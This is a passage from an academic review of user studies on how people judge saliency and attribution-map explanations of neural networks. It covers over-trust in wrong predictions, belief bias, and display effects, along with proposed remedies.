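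Neither finding applies directly to attribution maps, because it is unclear what counts as one cause in an image. A smooth patch over a dog's head looks like a single cause, but the network may use the ears and the muzzle separately. Counting each credited pixel as a cause doesn't help, because the uniform map, which is the smoothest possible, credits every pixel and would therefore be the most complicated explanation. Lombrozo's participants could also weigh simplicity against how common the diseases were, whereas someone looking at a map usually has no separate information about how likely it is to be right.

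### Ratings of cleaner maps

More direct evidence comes from a survey in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* of 65 graduate students with at least a year of experience in computer vision. They rated raw-gradient maps for ten images each from CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. Each image came with maps from three networks: one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training, and one with adversarial training plus a filter that smoothed its internal feature maps. The students did not know which network a map came from.

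They rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, whether the map gave enough information to understand the network's decision and whether it made them trust the classification. The table shows their average ratings, the ROAD score (higher is better here), and the networks' accuracy on ordinary test images. In cells with two numbers, the first is for Fashion-MNIST and the second for CIFAR-10.

| Training | Enough information | Trust | ROAD score | Accuracy |
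|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 0.22 / 0.20 | 89.9% / 90.9% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 0.21 / 0.23 | 79.9% / 80.5% |
| Adversarial, smoothed | 3.33 | 3.14 | 0.23 / 0.24 | 80.3% / 80.8% |

From the first row to the last, both of the students' ratings rose by more than a point, while the ROAD score, which measures faithfulness, rose by only 0.01 on one collection and 0.04 on the other. When the students saw all three maps side by side, 58 percent found the one from the smoothed network easiest to understand, 27 percent chose the one from adversarial training alone, and 15 percent chose the one from ordinary training.

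This does not show that people chose a less accurate map, because the three maps explain three different networks. Adversarial training may make a network rely on fewer pixels, in which case a cleaner map would be accurate. ROAD scores are also hard to compare between networks, because a network trained to withstand altered images may react differently when the test fills in pixels.

More worryingly, the students put more trust in the classifications of the two networks that made about twice as many mistakes on ordinary images. But those networks were far better at resisting attacks. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy under attack was 9.5 percent with ordinary training and 67.7 percent with adversarial training. Whether the extra trust was misplaced depends on which kind of image the network has to classify.

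It is also unclear what the students liked about the smoothed network's maps. The filter barely changed sparsity (the Gini index fell from 0.74 to 0.73 on Fashion-MNIST), so sparsity cannot explain the rise from 2.99 to 3.33. The study did not measure spatial smoothness. Students called the maps from ordinary training too noisy and those from adversarial training sharp but incomplete. They praised the smoothed network's maps for clarity, and one wrote that the map "better matches the object". Trust rose by only 0.06 with the filter.

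A stricter test would show people two maps of the same network, one known to be more faithful, and ask which describes the network better. The study had suitable material for this, because on the networks with ordinary training, IG had ROAD scores of 0.32 and 0.42, well above the raw gradient's 0.22 and 0.20. But the students rated only raw-gradient maps.

### Convincing explanations of wrong predictions

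In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) asked how often people believe a wrong prediction when it comes with an explanation. They ran 19 studies with 50 online participants each. In one task, participants saw a photograph with an explanation of the network's prediction and judged whether the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the name of the predicted class so participants could not compare it with the photograph.

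The table gives the share of predictions that participants believed for each of two heatmap methods. BagNet is a network that adds up evidence from small image regions, and its heatmap shows that evidence.

| Heatmap | Birds, correct predictions | Birds, wrong predictions | ImageNet, correct predictions | ImageNet, wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 70.8% | 55.2% |
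| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 66.0% | 64.4% |

Two methods that compare parts of a bird with examples from the training photographs gave similar results. Across all the methods, participants believed about 60 percent of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already believes. However, they had no comparison group without explanations, so they can't rule out that some participants tended to answer "correct" whatever they saw.

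A convincing map of a wrong prediction can also be perfectly accurate. BagNet predicts the class whose heatmap contains the most evidence, so the heatmap shows how the network reached its answer even when that answer is wrong. The participants in this case were wrong about the bird, but they may have understood the network correctly and simply concluded too much from the heatmap.

Participants also overestimated how well they understood the methods. On average, they rated their understanding at 3.8 out of 5 after the task, but at 3.5 after they learned their results. Several said they had expected to do better, and none said they had expected to do worse.

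### The expectation that a network sees as people do

People might trust a smooth map because it highlights what they expect the network to rely on, not because it is simple. If they expect the network to rely on the dog in a photo, they will believe a map that highlights the dog. They would then favour even a rough map of the dog over a smooth map of the sky, whereas a simplicity bias would lead them to favour the smooth one. In the survey above, the comments about noise and about matching the object suggest that both simplicity and expectation influenced people's judgments.

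Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, turned the expectation into a formula. Their theory assumes that people start by expecting the network to classify an image as they would. When they see a map, they compare it with the one they would have drawn to justify each possible answer. For a class $c$, an image $x$ and a map $e$,

$$P(c \mid e, x) \propto P(c \mid x)\; e^{-\lambda\,(1 - \mathrm{sim}_c)}$$

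Here $P(c \mid x)$ is the person's belief before seeing the map, and $\mathrm{sim}_c$ is the similarity between the map and the one the person would draw for class $c$. The constant $\lambda$ sets how strongly a poor match counts against a class.

The network could have classified one photograph in the study as "toaster" or "quill". Suppose someone at first thinks there is a 70 percent probability that the network chose "toaster". They then see a map with a similarity of 0.2 to the region they would outline for a toaster and 0.8 to the region they would outline for a quill. With $\lambda = 5$, the probability they give to "quill" rises from 30 to about 90 percent.

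Yang and colleagues tested the theory on 89 images. Some participants guessed the network's answer without a map, others guessed with one, and separate groups outlined the regions that mattered for each label. The formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the guesses of people who saw maps. This is strong evidence that people read a map by comparing it with their own reasons. The researchers did not ask them whether the map was faithful, and the theory assumes that they take it at face value.

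The theory also suggests why people might find a smooth map more persuasive even if they don't prefer simplicity. When people outline a region, they produce a solid patch. The study measured similarity by the cosine between two maps, which is 1 if they have the same pattern and 0 if they do not overlap. If a person would outline 16 pixels, a map that highlights exactly those has a similarity of 1. A map that highlights every second one has a similarity of only 0.71, although every highlighted pixel is in the expected place. People may therefore prefer smooth maps partly because they look as if a person had drawn them.

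In *HIVE*, however, participants' confidence in a prediction had almost no correlation with how well the Grad-CAM map covered the object. The class names were hidden, though, so participants had less information about what a good map should highlight. When Kim and colleagues revealed the correct class for ImageNet photographs, participants became slightly worse at a related task, picking the correct prediction from four. The researchers suggest that the name may have led participants to favour maps centred on the object, which was not a good guide to the correct prediction.

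### When the network does not reason like a person

An expectation of this kind can change which method does best in a test. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (González, Rogers and Søgaard, 2021) studied this effect with text. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems true instead of by its logic. For example, people may reject the argument "all mammals live on land, whales are mammals, so whales live on land" as illogical, although the conclusion follows from the premises.

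Their participants read a passage and a question, and predicted which words a language model would pick as its answer. One model had learned to answer questions and usually agreed with people. Another had learned a strange rule, which was to find the last word of the question and pick the first place where it occurs in the passage. Some participants saw the ten words with the highest attribution scores, and others saw no highlights. These are the shares of the models' answers that participants predicted correctly:

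| Highlights | Model that answers questions | Model that follows the rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 16% |
| IG | 84% | 58% |
| Raw gradient | 79% | 69% |

IG would have looked better in a study of the first model alone. With the second model, where common sense didn't help, the raw gradient beat IG by a statistically significant 11 points. Without highlights, participants kept choosing the right answer to the question about half the time, even though they saw the model's answer after every example.

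In a second experiment, participants saw the highlights for two models and chose the one that would work better in practice. This was easy with either method when one model followed the strange rule. When both models answered questions but one was clearly weaker, participants chose correctly 85 percent of the time with the raw gradient and 52 percent of the time with IG, which is close to chance. In half of their comments on the IG highlights, they complained that the words were irrelevant. González and colleagues leave open whether IG was the more faithful method. If it was, participants rejected accurate explanations because the highlighted words made no sense to them.

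The study exposes a weakness in any approval test that uses only accurate networks, though it does not concern smoothness. Such networks mostly agree with people, so people can approve of a method that simply highlights whatever they consider relevant. Colin and colleagues' husky-or-wolf network is a harder test because it relied on the background rather than on what people would consider relevant.

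### How the display changes what people see

People can misread even a faithful map. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) coloured the words of 150 short reviews, using a stronger red for a higher score. They told 50 online participants that the colours showed each word's influence on a model, and asked them to rate how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The scores were random, so any pattern in the 7,500 answers beyond the effect of the colour came from the readers or the display.

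Colour had by far the largest effect on participants' ratings of importance, as it should. But they also gave higher ratings to longer words (up to about eight letters), words in short sentences, and words with a strongly positive or negative meaning. One participant gave a full stop a middling score despite its red colour, because they could not see why a full stop would matter. A second study, with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, confirmed the effects of word length and sentence length.

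Schuff and colleagues think that long words seem more important because their coloured boxes are larger. Smoothing could have a similar effect on images. If it spreads one pixel's score over a patch of nine pixels, the total stays the same but the coloured area is nine times as large, so readers might overestimate the patch's importance. The study did not test this on images.

In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) asked 90 people whether Grad-CAM maps captured an object outlined in an image. Depending on their group, participants saw the maps as heatmaps, contour lines or masks that showed only which pixels were above a threshold. They viewed nine versions of each map with different display settings and selected every version they thought fitted the object.

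Viewers accepted an average of 3.6 of the nine versions when the map spilled over the object's edges, but only 2.4 when it left out parts of the object. Blurring a map that fits the object would usually make it spill over the edges, so viewers may tolerate the blur. But they were asked whether the map matched the object, and the correct answer doesn't depend on the network.

Zhao and colleagues also found that people accepted more versions when the map had low entropy, meaning in their study that most scores are either high or low with little in between. The study's design explains part of this apparent preference for simple maps. If a map contains only zeros and ones, moving the threshold from 0.2 to 0.8 changes nothing, so nearly all nine versions look the same and someone who accepts one will accept the others. A map with many intermediate values looks different at each setting, so only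 a few versions can fit.

### Legibility as a real requirement

People who favour simple maps can reply that an accurate explanation is useful only if people can read it. *HIVE* offers good evidence for this. Participants saw four BagNet heatmaps of a bird, one for each of four classes, and had to say which class the network had chosen. The answer was the class whose heatmap had the most red and the least blue, yet participants were right only 50 percent of the time when the network had classified the bird correctly and 30 percent when it had not, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

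Another method in the study, ProtoTree, classifies a photograph using a tree of 511 yes-or-no comparisons between parts of the image and stored examples. Its explanation shows the network's actual steps, but it overwhelmed people in pilot tests, so Kim and colleagues asked participants to judge only the last two comparisons. Even then, participants picked the right class from four only 34 percent of the time.

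Herman accepts that researchers often have to simplify an explanation so that people can understand it, but proposes doing this as a separate step. Researchers would first compute the most faithful explanation that the format allows, such as a decision tree 40 levels deep, and check it against the model without involving people. They would then cut the tree to ten levels for the reader. For an attribution map, this would mean computing and testing the unsmoothed map first, then smoothing it and reporting how much faithfulness was lost. A doctor could look at the smooth version and switch to the original when something seemed odd.

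Herman's other proposal builds the reader's beliefs into the calculation. Let $f_i$ be the model's output for input $i$, $e_i$ the output that the explanation predicts, and $u_i$ the output that the reader expects. If we add Herman's term for the reader to the usual squared error, the explanation minimises

$$\sum_i (f_i - e_i)^2 + C \sum_i (u_i - e_i)^2$$

where $C$, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly readers trust their own judgement over the explanation. Suppose the model's output is 0.9 and the reader expects 0.3. With $C = 0$ the explanation gives 0.9, with $C = 0.5$ it gives 0.7, and with $C = 1$ it gives 0.6. This makes the explanation less accurate on purpose, but the amount is known and researchers can set it to zero. Herman acknowledges that it is expensive to find out what readers believe, and that any influence left out of the formula would remain as a hidden bias.

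Other remedies change the test or the display. Kim and colleagues showed participants explanations for four possible classes at once, with the names hidden, so that one convincing picture was not enough to settle the answer. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, participants found the correct class 71 percent of the time when the network was right and 26 percent of the time when it was wrong. González and colleagues recommend including models of varying quality, as they did, and using invented topics that people have no prior beliefs about. They also warn that time pressure makes people rely more on their prior beliefs, and online workers have a reason to hurry. Schuff and colleagues replaced the coloured boxes with bar charts, which removed the effect of word length.

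Designers can also use knowledge of these biases to persuade people. Zhao and colleagues built a prototype that predicts how likely people are to accept a map as a match for the object under each display setting. They intend it to help designers anticipate misunderstandings, and stress that it does not identify a best setting. But a designer who wanted approval could choose the setting with the highest predicted acceptance. This would make the map more convincing but not more faithful.
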